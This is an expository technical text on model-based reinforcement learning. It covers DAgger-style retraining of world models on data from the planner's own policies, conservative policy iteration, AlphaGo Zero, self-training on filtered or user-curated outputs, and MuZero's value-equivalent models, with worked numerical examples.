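Ross and Bagnell's remedy extends DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger for learners that copy an expert. Such a learner makes a small mistake, ends up in a situation the expert never demonstrated, and makes more mistakes there. DAgger therefore lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, adds the answers to the record, and retrains the learner.

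In the version for models, the real system takes the expert's place:

```
repeat N times:
  1.  plan in the current model to get policy π_n
  2.  draw half of the new data from ν
      and the other half by running π_n in the real system
  3.  add all of it to the record
  4.  refit the model to the whole record by likelihood
```

(In the half that comes from π_n, each run stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, and only its last step goes into the record. The data then have the same discounting as J.)

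Apart from the exploration half, this is the retraining loop. Theorem 4.1 gives its guarantee:

```
J(best of π_1 … π_N)  ≤  J(mixture)  ≤  J(π′)  +  ε_plan  +  c_π′ · H · (ε_class + ε_regret)
```

The mixture policy picks one of π_1 to π_N at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end. ε_class is the smallest average error that any single model in the class could achieve over the whole record. ε_regret is the average regret of the refitting method, and it shrinks to zero if the method has low regret. The planning error is now an average over the rounds.

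The learned policy's mismatch factor no longer appears. With the earlier numbers, no planning error and a combined model error of 0.001, the last term is 2 × 90 × 0.001 = 0.18, compared with 4.59 for Batch.

To see why the factor disappears, split the model's effect on the comparison into two parts, as Vemula and colleagues do when they restate the argument. One part is the model's error in the situations that the learned policy visits, E_π, and the other is its error in those that π′ visits. Each counts with weight H/2. The error along π′ is at most c_π′ times the error on ν, E_ν. Because c_π′ is at least 1,

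```
E_π + c_π′ · E_ν   ≤   c_π′ · (E_π + E_ν)   =   c_π′ · 2 · (average error on the new data)
```

The last step holds because half of the data comes from each source. Multiplying by H/2 gives the term in the theorem. Batch has no data from π̂, so it can limit E_π only through c_π̂.

The comparison between 4.59 and 0.18 assumes the same model error in both cases, which favors the loop. The Batch model only has to fit ν, whereas the loop's model has to fit ν and every region that any of the policies visited. A limited model class will often do worse on the wider task. But the loop's model error could be much larger, up to 0.0255, before the loop lost its advantage.

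A bigger worry is that the model error has to be very small. Likelihood training controls the KL divergence, and the L1 error is at most the square root of twice that divergence. Guaranteeing an L1 error of at most 0.001 through this bound requires a divergence of at most 0.0000005. A divergence of 0.005, which would be excellent for most predictors, guarantees only that the L1 error is at most 0.1. With an L1 error of 0.1, the loop's error term is 18, so the theorem gives no assurance, because no policy can be worse than the optimal one by more than 10.

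### Which policy the guarantee covers

Theorem 4.1 bounds the cost of the best policy in the sequence and of the mixture. It doesn't guarantee that π_8 is better than π_7, as exact policy iteration would. To find the best policy, a laboratory has to test the candidates in the real system.

Most laboratories would use the last policy, which is based on the most data. Ross and Bagnell found that it often does equally well, but they guarantee this only if successive policies bring about situations that settle into a small region. A loop that cycles doesn't meet that condition.

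The guarantee also depends on the model class. According to Ross and Bagnell, either the loop finds a good policy or no model in the class has a low error on the accumulated record. The second outcome occurs in the low-reading laboratory if it draws half of every batch from the interval between −½ and ½, where the readings are lowest. The record then includes those low readings, but no straight line can represent a dip in the middle. A tilted line is lowest at one end, so the selector keeps sending its own half of the batch to an end and getting 2.33, and the policy never improves even though the regret goes to zero.

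That outcome is at least easy to detect, because the training error stays high. Batch can fail with a low training error, and then nobody sees the problem until the policy runs.

### Flying a simulated helicopter

Ross and Bagnell tested both procedures on a helicopter simulator with a 21-dimensional state and four controls, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. They tried three exploration distributions: small random deviations from the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the same expert with noise in its controls.

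In the hovering task, every model-based method fitted a linear model to 100 new transitions per round. Random forces pushed the helicopter about. One version also had a delay of one time step, which made the next state depend on more than the current one, and no model in the class could capture that dependence. The loop clearly beat Batch with each exploration distribution, both with and without the delay. Batch performed well with only one of the three distributions in each case. A method that adjusted the controller directly, without a model, improved only a little on the same amount of data.

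The loop's final policy also flew the helicopter better than the expert did. The expert's controller was based on a linear approximation of the true dynamics around the hovering position. Noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from that position, into states where the approximation was less accurate. Because its data included those states, the loop found a linear model that was better for the states its own policy visited.

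This is the same kind of specialisation as the line fitted on [1, 2]. The penalty for leaving the hovering position was not used to fit the model. It affected the matrices only through the planner, which decided where the helicopter flew and therefore which errors the fit had to keep small. The resulting predictor was more useful for hovering, and there was no sign that its predictions were distorted to favour hovering.

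The other task was the nose-in funnel, in which the helicopter circles an axis with its nose pointing inwards. The methods had to learn four rotations over 100 rounds of 500 transitions each. The linear model could differ at each moment of the manoeuvre. The first controllers couldn't perform the funnel. The loop learned to perform it well with every exploration distribution, while Batch did not.

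Ross and Bagnell also ran an older method by Abbeel and Ng, which uses the expert's demonstrations in the first round and afterwards collects data only from its own policies. It improved at first and then plateaued in hovering, and it improved only slightly in the funnel. Ross and Bagnell attribute both results to the lack of further expert data.

### Why half the data should come from exploration

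Abbeel and Ng's method never deletes the expert's demonstrations, but their share of the training data shrinks. If all batches are the same size, the demonstrations make up 2 percent of the data after 50 rounds. A model that can't fit everything will then fit the demonstrations less accurately and the rest slightly better, and the planner will lose the information about what better flying would look like.

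The derivation above shows how much the share matters. If a share λ of each batch comes from ν, the error term becomes

```
(H/2) · ε_model · max( 1/(1−λ),  c_π′/λ )
```

For λ = ½ this gives the 0.18 from before. For λ = 0.01 it is 9.0, almost the maximum total cost. The best share in this example is two thirds, with a term of 0.135, so an even split is close to ideal. (All of these figures again hold the model error at 0.001.)

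The dye laboratory resembles Abbeel and Ng's method in this respect, because all its random mixtures come at the start. Its selector gives some credit for uncertainty, so it also explores a little without random mixtures. Some systems don't need separate exploration. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) studies a learner that, like Keskin and Zeevi's, always acts on its best estimate. For certain linear systems, such a learner can perform very well without ever identifying the whole system.

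The contents of ν matter as much as its share. Ideally, ν samples the situations that a near-optimal policy would bring about, and experts or prior knowledge can often supply something close. Uniform exploration is safe, but it makes the mismatch factor grow with the number of situations and actions. Random behaviour can be far worse. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes a chain of 50 states with the goal at the right end, where two of the three actions lead left. An agent that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal.

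For a chemistry laboratory, the natural choice of ν would be the recipes of experienced chemists. If those chemists never use certain amines, then c_π′ is infinite for any policy that uses them, and the theorem cannot be used to compare against that policy.

Fixing the exploration half of the data also limits how much the selection objective can shape the record. Two laboratories with different objectives but the same ν still share half of their data distribution.

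### Smaller steps

Kakade and Langford had already asked how to restore improvement at every step when value estimates are approximate. They scale values to lie between 0 and the largest reward, R. If each estimate is off by at most ε, switching completely to the policy that looks best can lower the true value by up to 2γε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 this bound is 18ε, so with R = 1, an error of 0.01 can lower the true value by up to 0.18.

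Their method, conservative policy iteration, switches only partly:

```
π_new  =  (1 − α) · π  +  α · π′
```

The new policy follows the old policy π most of the time and takes the action from π′ with a small probability α. If the actions from π′ are better than those from π by a positive average amount A, in the situations that π visits, then setting α = (1−γ)A/4R guarantees an improvement of at least A²/8R. This holds even if π′ is worse than π in some of those situations.

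With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and A = 0.1, the step size α is only 0.0025 and the guaranteed improvement per step is 0.00125. The method stops when it can no longer find a policy with a large enough advantage. For a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem guarantees that this happens within 7,200 rounds.

An experiment selector could use the same idea. The laboratory would follow its old selector in most turns, try the new one in a few, and use the real results to check that the new choices are better. The selector would improve steadily, but this would take a great many experiments. The laboratory would still need good exploration, since how far the final policy falls from the best one again depends on a mismatch factor. Kakade and Langford's starting distribution for the agent plays the same role as ν.

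Kakade and Langford need the error in the estimated values to be small only on average over the situations that the current policy visits, although within each situation it has to be small for every action. Eshwar and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the requirement when they object that cautious methods like this one unrealistically need a learned approximation to be accurate for every situation and action.

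Eshwar and colleagues' own method keeps the full switch and changes the evaluation. Among the value estimates the approximator can express, it selects the one farthest above the previous estimate, subject to an inequality that keeps the estimate from exceeding the policy's true value. The estimates therefore never fall. A policy may still be worse than the previous one, but its true value can't drop below the current estimate. If a selector used this method inside a learned model, this lower limit would apply to values in the model, and the real value could still be lower because of model error.

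### Recent guarantees for models that are wrong

Newer theorems have the same general form as Ross and Bagnell's, with one term for the limits of the model class and another that shrinks as data accumulate. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) derives such guarantees for learners that are penalized for moving away from a reference policy. For problems with several steps, the theorem assumes that the learner's confidence estimates are sound, and a misspecified predictor may well violate that assumption.

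*Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes instead that the model's L1 error is at most τ for every situation and action. The mismatch factors then lose their importance, because the error stays within τ wherever the planner goes. In Ross and Bagnell's calculation, an error of at most 0.001 everywhere would give Batch a term of just 0.09. But τ is hard to know, because a laboratory can measure its predictor's error only where it runs experiments, and the planner may consider situations and actions outside them.

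Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, consider a model trained by likelihood with a low-regret method while another player keeps choosing policies. They bound the average gap between the reward the model predicts for each policy and the reward the policy earns. The bound falls over successive rounds to a level that depends on the best model in the class.

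However, a model can forecast a policy's reward accurately without leading to a better policy. The flat line in the low-reading laboratory forecasts its own batches correctly but still leaves the selector at the worst intervals. Ross and Bagnell's theorem supports a conclusion about improvement only because ν also tests the model where the better policy would go.

Retraining on the planner's own data has become a standard way to fix world models. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) studies planners that adjust a sequence of actions by following the model's gradients. The adjustments push the model into states that were not in its training data, where its errors build up. The paper's method adds new trajectories to the dataset and fine-tunes the model on them, similar to DAgger.

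The repair doesn't always work. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), language models write a world model of a game as program code, and a DAgger-style loop failed to teach them a rare rule. DAgger addresses a mismatch between training and test situations, but according to the paper, that mismatch was not the obstacle. More relevant data can't help if training on them doesn't improve the model.

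### When the goal is information

A selector that chooses experiments for their information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty, is still a policy with a goal, and the loop makes it better at gathering information.

The reward is unusual because it runs out as the selector learns about a recipe. For recipe B with a uniform prior, the first trial has an expected gain of 0.19 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats.) After 80 successes and 20 failures, another trial has an expected gain of about 0.005 nats. A recipe known to succeed with probability exactly one half has an expected gain of zero, even though its results remain unpredictable. A selector rewarded for surprise instead of information would keep earning reward from that recipe indefinitely.

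In policy iteration, the reward for an action in a given situation stays fixed. The value of a trial depends on what the predictor has already learned, so the loop fits policy iteration only if the situation includes the whole record. Ross and Bagnell's theorems are then nearly useless in practice, because long records almost never repeat. No exploration distribution could cover them well, and the mismatch factors could be enormous.

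A result by Dann and colleagues fits this case better. They define a decision problem in the real world where the reward for an action is the model's error about that action, measured by the earth mover's distance between the predicted and true outcomes. The model's error about the value of any policy in the original problem is at most a constant times the highest total reward that any policy can collect in this new problem. So if even the best error-seeking policy finds little error, a planner has little to exploit. They also prove that a procedure that alternates between looking for errors and refitting the model converges.

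A laboratory can't calculate this reward directly, because it doesn't know the true distribution of outcomes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes two practical substitutes. Some systems use past prediction errors as the reward, and others train several models and explore where the models disagree. Both methods collect data that a greedy selector would miss, and both produce measurable gains in the neglected regions.

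Unlike a selector pursuing a target yield, an error-seeking selector adds data wherever the predictor is weak. Dann and colleagues' limit applies to every policy in the class they consider, so the resulting predictor should be useful to selectors with many different goals. The laboratory can also use the information-seeking selector to collect exploration data and a second selector to pursue the target.

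*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) pursues the two aims one after the other. Each round of its loop collects at least one measurement from a region where the uncertainty still exceeds a threshold. Under the paper's assumptions, the loop ends after finitely many such rounds, and the algorithm then returns a policy that achieves close to the best possible reward.

The selector uses the predictor to estimate what it could learn, so the estimate misses whatever the predictor is wrongly confident about, such as group 2 in Dasgupta and Hsu's example. More turns of the loop would have improved that learner's choices only as judged by its own mistaken confidence.

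The whole system still has goals under an information objective. A planner that looks many experiments ahead would put off a synthesis that might clog the plate reader, because a clogged reader returns no more information. This preference for keeping informative experiments running would come from U and the planner, although nobody had asked for it. The refit would still use only the readings, but the record would have fewer results from mixtures that might clog the reader.

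## Predictors that learn the selector's own choices and results

Some predictors also forecast how a whole campaign will end or which experiment the selector will run next, so the correct forecast can depend on the selection objective.

### Forecasting how a campaign ends

Suppose a laboratory has three runs left and needs one success. Recipe F works 30 percent of the time and recipe G works 60 percent of the time. A selector that always runs F succeeds in 66 percent of campaigns (1 − 0.7³), and one that always runs G succeeds in 94 percent (1 − 0.4³).

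Let z be 1 if the campaign succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let v(s) be the forecast of success in situation s. Likelihood training raises the average of

```
z · log v(s)  +  (1 − z) · log(1 − v(s))
```

This average is highest when v(s) equals the share of campaigns at s that go on to succeed under the current selector. That share is the value V(s) of the selector's policy, with a reward of 1 for success and no discounting. So fitting campaign forecasts, unlike fitting p(y|x), is policy evaluation in the strict sense.

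The laboratory can add the improvement step by giving the predictor the next experiment as a further input. If the predictor's data come from campaigns that nearly always ran F but occasionally tried G, then with three runs left it learns to forecast 0.66 if the next run is F and 0.80 (1 − 0.4 · 0.7²) if the next run is G. A selector that picks the experiment with the higher forecast now runs G, and runs it again after each failure. The new campaigns succeed 94 percent of the time, and the predictor learns this at the next refit. The laboratory has then completed a round of policy iteration using only likelihood training and a complete record.

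Recording a neutral measurement instead of "success" doesn't remove the dependence on the selector's goals. In the dye laboratory, an accurate forecast of the 48th well's absorbance would indicate yellow if the selector had a yellow target and red if it had a red one. The instrument is the same in both cases, but the selector's 47 earlier choices affect what ends up in that well.

### AlphaGo Zero

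DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, learned the board game Go in a loop of this kind. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single neural network with two outputs, v and p. For each board position, v forecasts the game's result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and p gives a probability for every possible move.

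Before each move, the program searches ahead with 1,600 simulations. The search tends to try moves that p favours, then concentrates on those that lead to positions with a high v. The more simulations go through a move, the higher its search probability π. After the game, training adjusts the network to lower

```
(z − v)²  −  Σ_a π_a log p_a  +  c · ‖θ‖²
```

where z is 1 or −1 depending on who won. The first term is the error in forecasting the winner, and the second is the log loss for predicting the search's moves. The last is a penalty on large parameters. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* by Silver and Hassabis (2017), likewise describes a network that learns to predict moves and the eventual winner.

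The goal of winning reaches the network through its training data, since no term in this loss rewards the network for choosing a winning move. The search favors moves that v predicts will lead to a win, and the second term of the loss trains the network to predict those moves.

Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" because its moves are usually much stronger than those the network would pick alone. They call self-play with the search a "policy evaluation operator" because the winners of these games show how good the stronger policy is. Training adjusts the network to predict both the search's moves and the games' winners. They describe the whole algorithm as approximate policy iteration.

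The program started from random play. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60 games to 0 online.

Training on prediction alone produced a strong player, though a far weaker one than the full program. When the larger network played its most probable move without any search, its Elo rating was 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which had defeated the European champion. With the search, the rating was 5,185. A lead of 200 points on the Elo scale means winning about 75 percent of games.

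Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture and nearly the same loss on games between human experts. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. The main difference between the two was whose games they learned from.

AlphaGo Zero didn't need to select training data by outcome to improve, since it trained on the losers' positions as well as the winners'. But results determined which network generated the data, because a new network had to win more than 55 percent of 400 games against the current best before generating any. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about 2 percent of the time.

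The winner forecast can also affect the result it predicts. The program resigns games that look lost, so a forecast of defeat causes a defeat. To check for mistakes, it plays a tenth of its games to the end even when they look lost, and it sets the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5 percent of the games it would have resigned were winnable. A laboratory that abandons campaigns with poor forecasts would need a similar check.

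### How an objective gets into the likelihood gradient

A predictor of choices can also absorb an objective without a search. Let p_θ(x) be the model's probability of choosing experiment x in some situation. Draw experiments from this model and keep each one for the record with probability w(x). The share kept is W = Σ p_θ(x) w(x), so experiment x makes up p_θ(x) w(x)/W of the record. At the start of the refit, the average gradient of the log-likelihood is

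```
Σ_x [ p_θ(x) w(x) / W ] · ∇ log p_θ(x)
      =  (1/W) · Σ_x w(x) ∇p_θ(x)
      =  ∇W / W
```

The middle step uses the identity p∇log p = ∇p. The first step of likelihood training is therefore proportional to the gradient of W, the expected value of w. If w(x) is higher for experiments that serve the selection objective, training moves the model towards that objective, even though the loss does not include it.

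REINFORCE, a standard method of reinforcement learning, multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the reward that action earned. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proved that training a language model on its own valid answers gives a gradient in the same direction as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. The two gradients differ only in length, by a factor equal to the share of answers that are valid. The training data can also include answers from earlier versions of the model, with weights that correct for their different source.

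If w is the same for every experiment, ∇W is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Retraining a model on its own unfiltered choices therefore produces no change on average, though chance can still make the model drift.

The match with the gradient of W is exact only for the first step. After that the parameters have changed, while the data still come from the old model. But a full refit can't lower W either, as long as w stays fixed and the batch is large. For any new parameters θ′, the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, applied to u = p_θ′(x)/p_θ(x), gives

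```
W(θ′)  ≥  W(θ) · ( 1 + average of [log p_θ′(x) − log p_θ(x)] over the kept records )
```

If the new model fits the kept records better than the old one did, the average is positive and W rises, even for a limited model class. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same general relationship. When rewards are sparse, fitting curated data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. Their modified method tightens the bound with importance weights.

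The result is different for a predictor of outcomes. For any experiment x, its average gradient is

```
Σ_y P(y|x) · ∇ log p_θ(y|x)
```

Once the forecast is correct, p_θ equals P and the sum becomes Σ_y ∇p_θ(y|x), which is zero. It is zero for each x separately, so the selector cannot change it by changing the mix of experiments. For the recipe that works 70 percent of the time, the slope is zero at θ = 0.7. Deleting two of every three failures makes the slope at that point positive, which is why the forecast rose to 0.875.

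Some models predict both the choice and its outcome, so their log-likelihood is log p_θ(x) + log p_θ(y|x). Suppose the laboratory logs only successes. The outcome part learns to forecast success for every experiment. For the choice part, w(x) is the true success rate of experiment x, so likelihood training turns it into a policy that chooses successful experiments more often.

### From 10 percent to 99 percent

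Suppose one type of experiment succeeds 60 percent of the time and every other type succeeds 30 percent of the time. A model proposes the better type in 10 percent of cases. The laboratory runs every experiment the model proposes but logs only the successes. Experiments of the better type are twice as likely to be logged, so that type's odds double from 1:9 among the proposals to 2:9 in the log. The laboratory then refits the model to the log and uses it to propose the next batch, so the odds double again. After n rounds, the better type's share of the log is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 9).

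The pace depends heavily on which records go into each refit:

| Round | Newest kept records only | All kept records so far | Half newest kept records, half original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| 4 | 64% | 23% | 22% |
| 10 | 99% | 35% | 25% |

(These figures assume large batches and an exact fit. In the third column, the record starts with a batch that reflects the original 10 percent, and every round adds a batch of the same size.)

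If the laboratory refits on everything it has kept so far, the old records slow the selection down. The share still tends to 100 percent, but it takes more than 100,000 rounds to reach 99 percent. If half of each refit uses unselected data with the original mix, the share stops at 25 percent.

The same doubling can happen without deleting any results. Suppose the model proposes experiments and a separate selector accepts the better type twice as often because its forecast score is higher. The laboratory runs every accepted experiment and logs every result. This is pure input selection, so an outcome predictor can still learn the correct success rates from the record. But w(x) is now the acceptance rate, and if the model learns from the accepted choices, the better type's share of its proposals rises from 10 to 64 to 99 percent, as before.

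Keeping every result therefore protects a model that predicts outcomes, but not one that predicts choices. To remove the effect on the choice model, the laboratory would also have to train it on the rejected proposals.

Campaign forecasts, AlphaGo Zero's move predictions and this last example need only a record of choices and their results. The methods below need outcome selection or an equivalent weighting, in which someone or something judges the model's outputs and that judgement determines how much each output counts in training.

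### Reward-weighted regression

The older form of this idea weights successful actions more heavily instead of deleting failures. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control*, used it to control robots, building on work by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton. The learner acts, then refits its policy to its own actions by maximum likelihood, weighting each action by the reward that followed. An action with a reward of zero has no effect on the fit, as if the learner had deleted it.

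Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, derived the exact result of one refit:

```
π_new(a|s)  =  π(a|s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)
```

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward for taking action a and then following the old policy, and V(s) is the old policy's value. If one action has twice the Q of all the others, its odds of being chosen double. Using the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards raises the value by the variance of Q divided by V. In the example above, the variance is 0.0081 and the average success rate is 0.33, so the first refit should raise the success rate by about 0.025, which matches the actual rise from 0.33 to 0.355.

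Policy iteration would switch to the better type at once, whereas reward-weighted regression shifts to it gradually. Štrupl and colleagues proved that reward-weighted regression converges to an optimal policy if rewards are positive and the policy can take any form. Their proof does not cover a neural network that can only approximate the refitted policy.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats training a language model on its own filtered answers as a version of the same method, and gives STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as examples.

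### A language model that learns from its valid plans

Corrêa and colleagues tested the loop on planning puzzles with Qwen3 4B, a small language model. The puzzles involved stacking blocks, directing Mars rovers and pushing boxes in the game Sokoban, with 1,000 tasks of each kind. In each generation, the model attempted every task and a separate program checked the plans. The next model trained on the valid plans from all generations so far. When a task had several valid plans, only the shortest went into the training data.

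After five generations, the number of solved tasks had nearly tripled for the blocks puzzle and Sokoban and grown fivefold for rovers. The plans also became longer. In the blocks puzzle, the original model found mostly plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35.

Corrêa and colleagues also ran the blocks puzzle without the filter. The number of solved tasks rose from 52 to 79, compared with 154 with the filter. The unfiltered run used 4,017 attempts to train its last generation, while the filtered run used only 356, so the filter accounts for most of the improvement. They attribute the smaller gain to a better grasp of the puzzle language and the instructions. The identity predicts no average push from unfiltered samples, but it assumes that the samples follow the model's own probabilities exactly. Many systems sample in a way that favours likely words, which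 is itself a mild form of selection.

The same thing could happen without anyone planning it. People tend to publish a chatbot's answer when it works, and developers later train new models on text from the web. Corrêa and colleagues warn that users' choices then act as an unwritten reward function that could conflict with a model's safety training.

### Image generators trained on the pictures people pick

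Midjourney, an image generator, shows four pictures for each request and lets the user choose one to enlarge. The dataset JourneyDB includes pictures that users chose, so a later generator that trains on it learns from their choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when this cycle repeats.

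In their model, a user sees K pictures from the current generator p_t and picks one with probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the user's reward for picture x. The next generator fits the picked pictures by maximum likelihood. When K is very large, this gives

```
p_t+1(x)  =  p_t(x) · e^r(x)  /  (average of e^r under p_t)
```

If one kind of picture has a reward 0.69 higher than the rest, its e^r is twice theirs, so its odds double every round. Growth is slower when users choose among fewer pictures. With only two to choose from, such a kind goes from 10 percent to 27 percent after four rounds and 73 percent after ten.

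Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises every round by at least (K−1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the highest possible value of e^r. The rise stops only when all remaining pictures have the same reward. In the limit, the generator produces only pictures with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the first generator did.

The proof assumes that the reward is bounded and never changes, that every refit reproduces the picked distribution exactly, and that the first generator already gives the top-reward pictures some probability. Under these assumptions, the loop can only change the proportions of what the first generator could already produce, but a real network may generalise from the picked pictures to new ones. A language model gives almost every text a tiny positive probability, so the last assumption rules out very little in principle,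 though a good answer may be too rare to turn up in practice.

The loop is closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. RLHF maximises a learned reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. When K is very large, t rounds of picking and refitting give the same distribution as RLHF with β = 1/t. After ten rounds, for example, β is effectively 0.1. However, the generator in the loop never receives a reward or trains on the rejected pictures.

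They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each round, the generator made 50,000 images and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, according to a separate classifier, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned. This reward did not name any class, but the class proportions still became more and more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

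Adding real photographs prevented most of this. When two thirds of each training set was real, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose a little and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the generator can move from the real data, but the limit holds only if picked images make up a small enough share of the training set. When each image is picked from four, that share must be less than a quarter.

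### When the filters disagree

In practice, several people or processes with different goals may decide what stays in the data. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, considered a company that pays users to make bad choices on a rival's platform. They proved that the loop still raises the ordinary users' reward if the saboteurs' reward is positively correlated with it. If the correlation is negative, the ordinary users' reward may rise, fall or swing up and down.

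Their formula for large K applies to the doubling example. Suppose a share φ of users prefer every other type to the better one by two to one, while the remaining users prefer the better type by two to one. If φ is at most 1/3, the better type takes over completely. If φ is between 1/3 and 2/3, the better type's share settles at 2 − 3φ, which is 80 percent when φ is 0.4. Above 2/3, it disappears. A loop can therefore optimise the majority's objective almost perfectly even when a sizeable minority has the opposite one.

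Adding real data does not reliably solve this problem. Wei and Zhang show that when the two rewards are negatively correlated, the ordinary users' reward is no longer guaranteed to stay above its level in the real data. Real data limits how far any filter can move the model but doesn't change the direction in which a bad filter moves it.

A laboratory can have conflicting filters by accident. For example, it might keep only high-yield runs while its plate reader fails to record thick mixtures. If thick mixtures tend to have high yields, the plate reader loses some of the runs the laboratory wants to keep, and a choice model trained on the remaining records may not improve the yield.

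### When preferences follow the model

The objective may also change as the loop runs. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users gradually come to prefer whatever the generator shows them most often. The loop can then settle on any one kind of picture, so that the generator produces only that kind and users want only that kind. A kind takes over if its initial share is large enough and users' initial preferences are close enough to it.

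In the CIFAR-10 experiments, users who initially preferred aeroplanes drove the share of aeroplanes from about 10 percent to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, the generator moved towards cats instead. These runs show that the starting preference matters, but they are weak evidence about drifting preferences, because the preference moved only 1 percent of the way towards the generator's output in each round and kept about 82 percent of its original weight after 20 rounds. A fixed preference would probably have led to much the same collapse.

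Mixing in enough reference data, such as real photographs, makes the loop settle at the same point wherever it starts. With the strength of preference used in the experiments, the proof's condition allows at most about one picked image for every ten billion in the training set. The experiments used one in ten, and runs with different starting preferences still ended up close to each other. The theorem therefore requires far more reference data than is needed, at least in this case.

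Choosing the reference data carefully can reduce the amount needed. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each above 8 percent of the generator's output, even though users started out preferring aeroplanes. When an even mix of real photographs made up half of the training set, all four classes fell below 8 percent. A mix designed to favour those classes kept all four above that level while making up only a third of the training set. The designed mix had a slightly higher total cost, 44,043 units compared with 41,000, because the protected classes were more expensive to collect.

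## Comparison with models trained for planning, such as MuZero

A laboratory that wants its predictor to serve a goal can put the goal into the training loss instead of relying on the choice of data. DeepMind trained the world model in MuZero, which it developed after AlphaGo Zero, this way. Comparing the two methods shows how much of the same effect a selector can produce through the choice of data alone.

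### How MuZero trains its model

AlphaGo Zero's search used the real rules of Go to work out the position after each move. MuZero has to learn a substitute for the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a network with three parts:

- The representation function turns the observations so far, such as screen images, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
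- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and a forecast r of the immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a forecast v of its value and a probability p for each action.

To plan, MuZero searches through hidden states. To train, it takes a stretch of recorded play, computes the hidden state at the start, and applies the dynamics function to the actions it really took over the next K = 5 steps. The loss adds up the errors at each step k:

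```
Σ_k [ loss_r(u_k, r_k)  +  loss_v(z_k, v_k)  +  loss_p(π_k, p_k) ]   +   c · ‖θ‖²
```

Here u is the reward that MuZero received, and π is the probabilities that its search assigned to the actions. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari games, z is the discounted reward over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the discounted reward after them.

MuZero's loss has no term that compares the hidden state with the next board or screen. If clouds drift across the screen without affecting the score, the model can leave them out without increasing the loss. Like AlphaGo Zero's loss, it also has no term that rewards a high score. But the goal determines what the network is trained to predict, so a different goal would change the gradient even if the recorded observations and actions stayed the same.

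AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, was given the rules of its games. MuZero matched it at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. MuZero also beat the best previous program in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the real rules even when the search took 10 seconds per move, about 100 times longer than in training. In Atari, performance stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may be less accurate in Atari than in Go.

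### Different models, same plans

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what such a model has to get right. Take a policy π and a function v that gives every state a number. A model turns these into an update, the Bellman update:

```
(T_π v)(s)  =  average of [ r(s, a) + γ · v(s′) ]
```

The average is over actions a chosen by π and next states s′ drawn from the model. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy π and every function v in those sets.

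Their paper contains a small world with three states and two actions, a and b. Entering state 1 earns a reward of 1. From states 2 and 3, every action leads back to state 1. The best plan in state 1 is therefore to choose the action more likely to lead back to state 1. The table gives the probabilities of going from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3. The second row is an added example, and the other rows come from the paper.

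| | Action a | Action b | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True world | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |
| Value-equivalent model | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | a |
| Likelihood fit, limited class | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | b |
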